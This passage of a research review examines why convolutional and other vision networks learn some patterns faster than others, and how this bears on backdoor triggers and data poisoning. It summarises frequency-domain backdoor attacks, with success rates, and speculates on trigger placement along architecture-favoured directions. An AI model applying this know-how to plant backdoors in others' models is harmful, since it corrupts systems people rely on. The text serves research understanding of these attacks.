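Not all faint noise would be linearly separable. For random points with random labels in two classes, a linear rule can usually separate the classes only if there are fewer than about twice as many points as dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the limit is about 6,100 points, but the training set has 50,000 images. Near-perfect separability at that size means that the changes within a class share some structure.

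To test whether separability was the cause, Yu and colleagues made artificial changes designed only to be linearly separable. These worked as well as the elaborate ones and took seconds to produce for ImageNet, where earlier methods took dozens of hours. The test is convincing because it removes almost everything else that the earlier attacks had in common.

Later work builds on the same property. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) generates its changes with linear classifiers alone, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on features only deep networks can detect. Faint, noise-like changes aren't enough by themselves, however. The paper notes that ordinary adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a trained classifier fail, don't mislead networks during training in the same way. This is probably because those changes are tailored to individual images and needn't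 share a direction within a class.

Yu and colleagues' result shows which features a trained network relies on, but not when the network learns them. The kernel theory gives some reason to expect that it learns them early, because linear functions are among the fastest to learn. The changes also affect training more than their faint appearance suggests, because every image carries one.

Suppose all images of a class receive the same pattern and no pixel changes by more than 8/255, a common limit. The pattern's norm is then at most 1.74. In a dataset with ten equal classes, the pattern of one class adds a variance of up to $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 1.74^2 \approx 0.27$ in its direction. A backdoor trigger of norm 3.2 at a 1% poison rate adds only about 0.10. In the linear model of learning speed, the network would initially learn the fainter pattern faster because it appears in ten times as many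 images.

However, the network receives the sum of a photograph and the added change, not the change alone. Even if the changes are perfectly separable, the altered photographs may not be if the original photographs vary widely in the same directions as the changes.

### Three meanings of "simple"

Low image frequency, low response frequency and linear separability are all reasonable meanings of "simple", but they don't coincide. For a backdoor, linear separability means that some weighted sum of the pixels is above a threshold for every triggered picture and below it for every clean one. Four imaginary triggers show how the meanings come apart:

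| Trigger | Image frequency | Response frequency | Linearly separable from clean pictures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed checkerboard, strong compared with the clean spread | High | Low | Yes |
| The same checkerboard, added to some pictures and subtracted from others | High | Higher | No |
| A slight brightening | Low | Low | No |
| A brightening just large enough to make every picture brighter than the brightest clean one | Low | High | Yes |

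The strong checkerboard resembles FTrojan's fastest wave. Only its image frequency is high, and that doesn't hinder learning.

A linear detector can't separate clean pictures from pictures with the checkerboard $\eta$ added or subtracted. If a weighted sum is above the threshold for both $x + \eta$ and $x - \eta$, it is also above the threshold for their average, the clean picture $x$. Along the line from $x - \eta$ to $x + \eta$, the network has to give the target label at both ends and the ordinary label in the middle, so its score for the target label must fall and rise again. Spectral bias predicts that the network would learn this trigger more slowly than one that always adds the checkerboard, although both have the same image frequencies.

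The slight brightening is low-frequency in both senses, but it makes a useless trigger because ordinary photographs vary so much in brightness. The function the network should learn is nearly flat, so the network can learn it quickly, but the attacker gains nothing.

With the larger brightening, a linear rule separates the two groups perfectly, but the gap in brightness between them is tiny. The correct output jumps from one label to the other across that gap, and a sharp jump contains high response frequencies. A network would probably learn to classify most pictures correctly early in training and the ones near the gap much later. A linearly separable trigger is therefore easy to learn only when the gap is wide compared with the variation within each group.

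## Why do some architectures favour particular image frequencies?

Moving an FTrojan trigger from one frequency to another, at equal strength, changed its attack success rate by more than the spread of clean images could explain. The network's architecture may account for some of the rest. Photographs are poorly suited to testing this because they vary much more at some frequencies than at others. A cleaner test needs data in which every pattern is equally easy to separate, so that any remaining difference between patterns comes from the network.

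### Equally separable patterns

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, built such data from synthetic grey images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each image has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and takes the form

$$x = \epsilon\, y\, v + w,$$

where $v$ is a fixed pattern of norm 1 and $w$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction except $v$. The pattern is a single Fourier wave, and the datasets differ only in which wave it is. Each has 10,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In the main experiment $\epsilon = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$.

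The pattern is very faint compared with the noise, which has a typical norm of about 96. But there is no noise along $v$, so the sign of $v \cdot x$ gives the correct label for every image. Logistic regression, a plain linear classifier, learned this rule for every wave at every noise level.

The deep networks did worse. VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 all reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, but classified new images well only for some waves. For the other waves, they had memorised the noise. LeNet, a small early convolutional network, sometimes failed to fit even the training images.

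Logistic regression has an advantage here, largely unrelated to the waves, because it can't memorise the training set. A linear rule can't separate 10,000 randomly labelled points in about 1,000 dimensions, so it can't fit the training set from the noise alone and has to use the pattern. A deep network has enough capacity to memorise the set, which may explain why the deep networks sometimes fail, but not why the same network succeeds on one wave and fails on another.

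The preference also showed up in training time. With the noise reduced to $\sigma = 0.5$, the networks still needed many more steps to reach a small training loss for some waves than for others.

### Why this isn't the frequency principle

In all these tasks, the function to learn depends only on the score $v \cdot x$, and in the same way for every wave. Replacing a slow wave with a checkerboard changes the direction in image space along which the function varies, without making the function steeper or more wavy.

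Each response frequency is a vector with a length and a direction. If a function depends only on $v \cdot x$, all its response frequencies point along $v$. Changing the wave $v$ rotates these vectors without changing their lengths. The frequency principle ranks response frequencies by length, so it predicts the same training time for every wave. The differences that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured show that architectures favour some directions over others.

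A direction in the space of images is itself an image, so it has its own image frequencies. This means a network can favour functions that vary along low-frequency directions over equally smooth functions that vary along high-frequency ones.

The rotation argument implies that a fully connected network trained by gradient descent has no such preference. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues proved that logistic regression and a ReLU network with one hidden layer treat all directions alike at the start of training. In their experiments, a fully connected network with three hidden layers generalised perfectly in every direction they tried.

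### How pooling creates a preference

When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed all pooling layers, the networks became almost equally accurate on the different waves. Accuracy also improved, although a network without pooling technically has more capacity to memorise.

Pooling can destroy the information in some waves. Average pooling, for example, replaces each group of neighbouring pixels with its average. Averaging a row of eight pixels in pairs turns the alternating row $(1, -1, 1, -1, \dots)$ into zeros. A wave with three cycles keeps about 38% of its amplitude, but four averages are too few to represent three cycles, so it looks like a wave with one cycle, an effect called aliasing. Any noise in the original one-cycle wave keeps 92% of its amplitude and is added to what remains of the three-cycle wave.

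For a row of $D$ pixels pooled in groups of $S$, let $M = D/S$. Let $\hat x[\ell]$ be the amount of wave $\ell$ in the row and $\hat m[\ell]$ the factor by which averaging multiplies it. The amount of wave $t$ after pooling is

$$\hat z[t] = \frac{1}{\sqrt S}\sum_{k=0}^{S-1} \hat m[kM+t]\;\hat x[kM+t],$$

so $S$ different waves collapse into one. From this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues derive the best accuracy that any classifier can reach after pooling when the classes differ in wave $\ell$:

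$$\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\,|\hat m[\ell]|}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{S}{2N_\ell}}\right).$$

$N_\ell$ is the sum of the squared averaging factors of the $S-1$ other waves that collapse into the same wave as $\ell$ does. The factor $|\hat m[\ell]|$ measures how much of the signal survives, and $N_\ell$ measures how much noise is added to it. The factor $S$ doesn't follow from the equation for $\hat z$, because pooling scales signal and noise alike. But $S$ is the same for every wave, so it doesn't change their ranking.

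The table shows the results for eight pixels averaged in pairs. A direct calculation gives the same accuracies as the formula in this case. The last column is a measure of training speed, explained below.

| Cycles across the row | Amplitude kept | Best accuracy after pooling ($\sigma = 3$) | Curvature ratio $\zeta$ ($\sigma = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 92% | 79% | 3.4 |
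| 2 | 71% | 63% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 38% | 55% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0% | 50% | 0 |

A convolutional layer before the pooling could prevent most of this loss by filtering out the interfering noise. The best possible accuracy would then be the same for every wave that pooling doesn't completely erase. But gradient descent still has to find that filter, and pooling makes some filters harder to find than others.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show this with an idealised linear network, by calculating how sharply the loss curves as the filter changes. They compare the curvature due to the signal with the largest curvature due to the noise:

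$$\zeta(\ell) = \frac{\epsilon^2\, \hat m[\ell]^2}{\sigma^2 \max_t \hat m[t]^2}.$$

Large steps overshoot where the loss curves sharply, so the curvature from the noise limits the step size. If the signal's curvature is much smaller, steps of that size make little progress on learning the signal. Training is fast when $\zeta$ is well above 1 and slow when it is around 1 or below. In the example, the three-cycle wave is in the slow range even at the lower noise level.

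The same reasoning applies to the earlier linear model of trigger learning if a fixed filter precedes it. The filter weakens the trigger and the clean variation along the same wave by the same factor, so their ratio and the trigger's final effect stay the same. But the exponent that sets the learning speed is multiplied by $\hat m[\ell]^2$, so the model would initially learn a three-cycle trigger at about 15% of the speed of a constant one. This inference ignores aliasing, but it suggests that pooling can slow the learning of a trigger without reducing its final effect.

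### Neural anisotropy directions

In the eight-pixel example, lower-frequency waves always do better, but real networks have many layers, and their accuracy did not fall steadily as the frequency rose. Fourier waves were also chosen for convenience, and the patterns a network learns most easily might be different.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore define a network's neural anisotropy directions as a set of perpendicular patterns, ranked by how strongly the architecture favours separating data along them. To estimate them, they draw many random sets of starting weights, measure how the untrained network's output responds to each pixel, and apply principal component analysis to the responses, which puts the patterns with the strongest responses first. The method needs no training or data. For the idealised pooling network, it ranks the waves by $\hat m[\ell]^2$, as the analysis of training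 speed does.

The leading directions differ between architectures. ResNet-18's contain combs of separate, sharp frequencies, and DenseNet-121's don't run in order from low to high frequency. When the researchers built their two-class datasets from these directions instead of waves, test accuracy fell steadily from the first direction to the last. LeNet and ResNet-18 also took longer to train on the later directions, even when the noise was low enough for them to reach almost 100% test accuracy on every direction.

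More training data reduced the problem, and with enough examples ResNet-18 generalised along every direction. Choosing the direction well could therefore help an attacker who poisons very few images more than an attacker who poisons many, although this work includes no test of that.

### What happens on CIFAR-10

To test the directions on photographs, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced each CIFAR-10 training image's content along two consecutive anisotropy directions with values of $+0.05$ or $-0.05$ that encoded its class. A linear rule could then label the whole training set from these values alone. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on the modified images and tested it on ordinary ones.

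Test accuracy was very low when the signal lay along the first directions, but when it lay along the last ones, the network classified ordinary images almost as well as it would have without the signal. The researchers suggest that a network uses the earliest directions that are enough to separate the training data and ignores useful features in later directions.

This is similar to the unlearnable data described earlier, except that the size of the signal is fixed and only its direction changes. It suggests that a given architecture could learn one trigger much more easily than another of equal norm. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues warn that attackers could use the directions to build stronger backdoors.

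But the signal was in every training image, while a trigger may be in only 1% of them. The experiment also measured clean accuracy rather than attack success, and clean accuracy depends on more than how much the network relies on the signal. If the network relies on a direction along which ordinary photographs vary a lot, that variation will be much larger than signal values as small as 0.05, and the network's answers will be essentially random. A signal in a direction where photographs hardly vary would reduce clean accuracy less, even if the network relied on it just as much.

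In another test, the researchers expressed each CIFAR-10 image in terms of the anisotropy directions and reversed their order, moving content from the first direction to the last, and so on. This rotation loses no information. Convolutional networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was much lower. The directions these architectures favour evidently match the useful content of photographs well, which is presumably one reason researchers adopted them.

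### The training data's share

Training may change which image frequencies a network favours. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) argue in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* that convolutional networks become most sensitive to the frequencies most common in their training data.

Their theory uses a linear convolutional network with weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. A Fourier transform turns each convolution into a separate multiplication for each frequency, so the penalty acts on every frequency separately. For a single layer and a squared-error loss, the network's weight at a frequency is approximately

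$$\frac{\tau}{\tau+\lambda}$$

times the weight it would have without the penalty, where $\tau$ is the variance of the training images at that frequency and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, a frequency with variance 9 keeps 90% of its weight, and one with variance 1/9 keeps only 10%. With more layers, the penalty on the combined weights pushes harder towards using few frequencies, so the theory predicts that deeper networks follow the data more closely.

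To test this on non-linear networks, Godfrey and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and on ten easy ImageNet classes, and then on copies of both datasets with the low frequencies removed. They measured how much each network's output changed in response to a tiny amount of each wave. Networks trained on ordinary images were generally most sensitive to low frequencies. Training on the filtered images shifted the sensitivity towards the frequencies that remained. In networks that closely resembled the theoretical one, greater depth and stronger weight decay both improved the match with the data.

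The predictions were less reliable in other settings. They could fail in networks whose residual connections let a signal skip layers, such as the ResNets that many backdoor studies use. They also failed for a contrastive loss, which trains a network to place related images close together. Networks trained on filtered images stayed somewhat sensitive to the lowest frequencies, even though those images didn't contain them.

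Before training, most of the networks Godfrey and colleagues tested were about equally sensitive to all frequencies, which seems to conflict with the anisotropy directions. But they averaged over all waves with the same overall frequency, which would hide much of a pattern of regularly spaced sharp peaks. Even with this averaging, some networks, including the ResNets, were more sensitive to some frequencies than to others.

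Poisoned images are part of the training data, so they raise the variance at the trigger's own frequencies. Under the weight-decay formula, a sufficiently strong trigger can therefore keep most of its weight despite the penalty. In the earlier example with a 1% poison rate, the checkerboard of amplitude 0.1 raises the variance in its direction from 0.01 to about 0.11. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it would keep about 92% of its weight. The checkerboard of amplitude 0.01 barely changes the variance and would keep only about 52%.

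### Networks that use only the dominant frequencies

Gradient descent itself can produce a preference of this kind, even without weight decay. *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis, 2023) reports this in a linear network with one convolutional layer, whose filter is as large as the image, followed by a fully connected layer.

This network learns the differences between classes in stages, with broad distinctions before fine ones. Suppose that a distinction has strength $s$ in the data and that the network has so far learned a part $a$ of it. Let $\phi_j$ be the amount of frequency $j$ in the distinction and $k_j$ the amount in the network's filter. If each distinction has its own frequencies and the filter starts small, then approximately

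$$\frac{1}{2n\lambda}\,\frac{d|k_j|^2}{dt} = |k_j|^2\,|\phi_j|\,(s-a),$$

where $n$ is the width of the image and $\lambda$ is now the learning rate. At first $a$ is near zero, and each frequency in the filter grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $|\phi_j|$. Once $a$ reaches $s$, all growth stops.

Small differences in $\phi_j$ therefore lead to large differences in the filter. If one frequency is twice as strong in the data as another and both start equal in the filter, the weaker one grows by a factor of only about 32 in the time the stronger one grows by a factor of 1,000. The final filter contains almost only the dominant frequencies, whether those are high or low. On simple shapes and on four classes of CIFAR-10, the trained filters contained only a few frequencies. Pinson and colleagues confirmed that learning also happens in stages in deeper, non-linear networks, but their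 reported results for those networks don't show which frequencies the filters kept.

Pinson and colleagues describe their result as "seemingly at odds" with spectral bias and leave the relation between the two to future work. Most of the conflict disappears when the two meanings of frequency are distinguished. Their result concerns image frequencies, whereas spectral bias concerns the response frequency of the function a network learns. Their network can compute only linear functions, so it has no high-response-frequency function to learn later.

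The equations also support the idea that pooling contributes to the frequency preference. When each class consists of a single wave, the learning speed depends on the wave's strength in the data and on a factor $d$, which is 1 for a constant image and about 0.71 for every other wave. Without pooling, a low-frequency wave and an equally strong checkerboard are therefore learned at the same speed. Convolution with full-sized filters, by itself, favours almost no frequency over another.

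Once a frequency has grown in the filter as the network learns one distinction, it starts out larger when the network learns the next. This might make a trigger easier to learn if it used the same frequencies as the clean classes. But networks often learn triggers before the clean classes, and the benefit would then be small.

### Frequency shortcuts in clean data

A network that can label its training images from a few frequencies, known as a frequency shortcut, may not learn the shapes of the objects in them. Pinson and colleagues suggest that their mechanism could help explain these shortcuts and the tendency of convolutional networks to rely on texture, since a regular texture consists of few frequencies.

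Godfrey and colleagues review earlier evidence from unpoisoned images. Jo and Bengio (2017) trained classifiers on images filtered in one way, tested them on images filtered in another, and found large drops in accuracy. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) removed one band of frequencies at a time from the test images and found that the networks' reliance on each band varied greatly between datasets.

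A backdoor trigger with a fixed spectrum resembles a shortcut that an attacker has planted. Natural shortcuts show that convolutional networks can use different parts of the spectrum, and that the frequencies they use depend heavily on what distinguishes the classes in the dataset.

### Fourier heatmaps

If a network favours certain frequencies, an attacker could try to measure them and put the trigger there. The usual tool is a Fourier heatmap. To make one, a researcher adds a single wave of fixed strength to a batch of test images and records a trained classifier's error rate on them. Repeating this for every wave gives a map with one point per image frequency, which shows which waves cause the most errors.

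In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, Hammoud and Ghanem (2022) used these maps to build an attack. They trained a clean network, selected the waves it was most sensitive to, and replaced the poisoned images' content at those waves with fixed values. The average change to an image had a norm of at most 1 on the smaller datasets and at most 2 on ImageNet. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 72.31% at a poison rate of 0.2% and 99.44% at 1%.

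To find out whether the heatmap helped, they compared the most sensitive frequencies with random ones and with the least sensitive ones, using a ResNet-18 on ImageNet:

| Frequencies | PSNR | ASR at 1% poison | ASR at 2% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 47.26 dB | 87.74% | 98.01% |
| Random, first set | 47.62 dB | 53.91% | 60.49% |
| Random, second set | 46.62 dB | 56.88% | 66.11% |
| Least sensitive, fainter | 51.23 dB | 22.58% | 55.96% |
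| Least sensitive, stronger | 31.23 dB | 0.31% | 92.81% |

The random sets are the fairest comparison, because they change the image about as much as the most sensitive set does. The most sensitive set's ASR was more than 30 points higher than theirs at both poison rates. The least sensitive frequencies are harder to judge, because one of those triggers was about 1.6 times fainter than the most sensitive set's trigger and the other was about six times stronger. The stronger one went from complete failure to an ASR above 90% when the poison rate doubled, so single results at these rates may be unreliable.

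Hammoud and Ghanem say the advantage arises because a network relies on its most sensitive frequencies for its ordinary task, so it can easily learn a trigger there. But the heatmap's set was also larger than the random sets, with about 2% of all frequencies compared with about 0.5%, and more frequencies give a detector more evidence to add up. Hammoud and Ghanem also note that random and least sensitive sets generally include low frequencies, where the variation between photographs hides a trigger best, whatever the network's sensitivity.

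An experiment with borrowed heatmaps makes their explanation less convincing. Hammoud and Ghanem poisoned CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 with triggers they had designed for other architectures:

| Source of the trigger | ASR at 0.1% poison | ASR at 0.4% poison | ASR at 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 itself | 1.54% | 85.05% | 99.44% |
| WideResNet-34 | 2.86% | 93.63% | 99.12% |
| ResNet-34 | 35.82% | 95.16% | 98.46% |
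| VGG-19 | 50.77% | 95.16% | 96.92% |

At the two lower rates, every trigger made for another architecture did better on ResNet-18 than ResNet-18's own trigger. The first row comes from a separate set of runs with slightly higher clean accuracy, so small gaps mean little, but matching the trigger to the architecture had no visible benefit. With its own trigger, VGG-19 reached an ASR of only 0.44% at the lowest rate, far below what the same trigger achieved on ResNet-18. The architecture that learned the trigger seems to have mattered more than the one that supplied the heatmap.

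### Sensitivity and speed of learning

A heatmap shows how a network responds after training on clean images, so it doesn't directly measure how easily the network would learn a new response. The two may be correlated, but a clean network can respond weakly to a checkerboard simply because its training images contained none, and still learn the pattern quickly once poisoned images make it useful.

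Learning can also make a network sensitive to particular frequencies. Hammoud and Ghanem's heatmaps of backdoored networks showed that random triggers produced spots of high sensitivity at exactly the frequencies they used. Triggers at the least sensitive frequencies raised sensitivity a lot, while those at already sensitive frequencies changed the maps only slightly. Patches and blended images also changed the maps considerably. A heatmap made after poisoning therefore can't show which frequencies were originally easy to learn.

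Different measures of sensitivity disagree. Godfrey and colleagues found that networks trained on photographs were most sensitive to low frequencies, but the least sensitive sets of frequencies in Hammoud and Ghanem's heatmaps include low ones. Godfrey and colleagues measured how a network's output responds to a tiny change, while the heatmaps show errors after a larger change. The two studies also used different networks, and residual connections were an exception to Godfrey and colleagues' predictions.

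The anisotropy directions are more closely related to learnability, because they describe the network before training and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues checked them against training time. A useful test would compare triggers along early and late directions, with the same norm, the same spread of clean data along each direction and a low poison rate, and count the training steps each trigger needs to reach a fixed attack success rate (ASR).

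### Vision Mamba and transformers

Wu and Zhang (2025), in *BadViM*, used heatmaps to attack Vision Mamba, which reads an image as a sequence of patches. The model carries information from patch to patch in a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. They measured how much each wave raised the model's loss, then made a trigger by filling the most sensitive frequencies with random noise. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the ASR was at least 99.5% for two Mamba models.

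This is weak evidence about how well the heatmap predicted learnability, because Wu and Zhang didn't compare its frequencies with others. They also controlled the whole training process and added a loss that pushes the hidden state of triggered images towards the average hidden state of the target class. That loss could install a backdoor at many other frequencies. The attack did just as well on a ResNet-18, with an ASR of 99.98% on CIFAR-10, so its success doesn't depend on anything specific to Mamba.

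The argument about the architecture is more about where a trigger appears in the image than about its frequency. The hidden state gradually loses information about earlier patches, so the effect of a small local trigger can fade before the model reaches the end of the sequence. A trigger spread over the whole image is present at every step. By this reasoning, any pattern that covers the image, smooth or fine-grained, has an advantage over a small patch.

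Wu and Zhang also report that the sensitive frequencies are often in the low to middle range, and they say this is why their trigger survives JPEG compression. This fits the finding on time series that recurrent networks, which also work step by step, are more sensitive to low frequencies than convolutional and self-attention networks are.

Vision transformers, which compare image patches by self-attention, remain the main gap in this research. Hammoud and Ghanem tested six convolutional networks, Wu and Zhang tested none of their triggers on a transformer, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues named transformers as a natural next step. Based on the pooling analysis, a transformer's preferences among image frequencies could be quite different from those of a convolutional network. A standard vision transformer passes all the pixels of a patch through a learned linear layer instead of averaging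 them, so it need not lose the high frequencies that average pooling removes.
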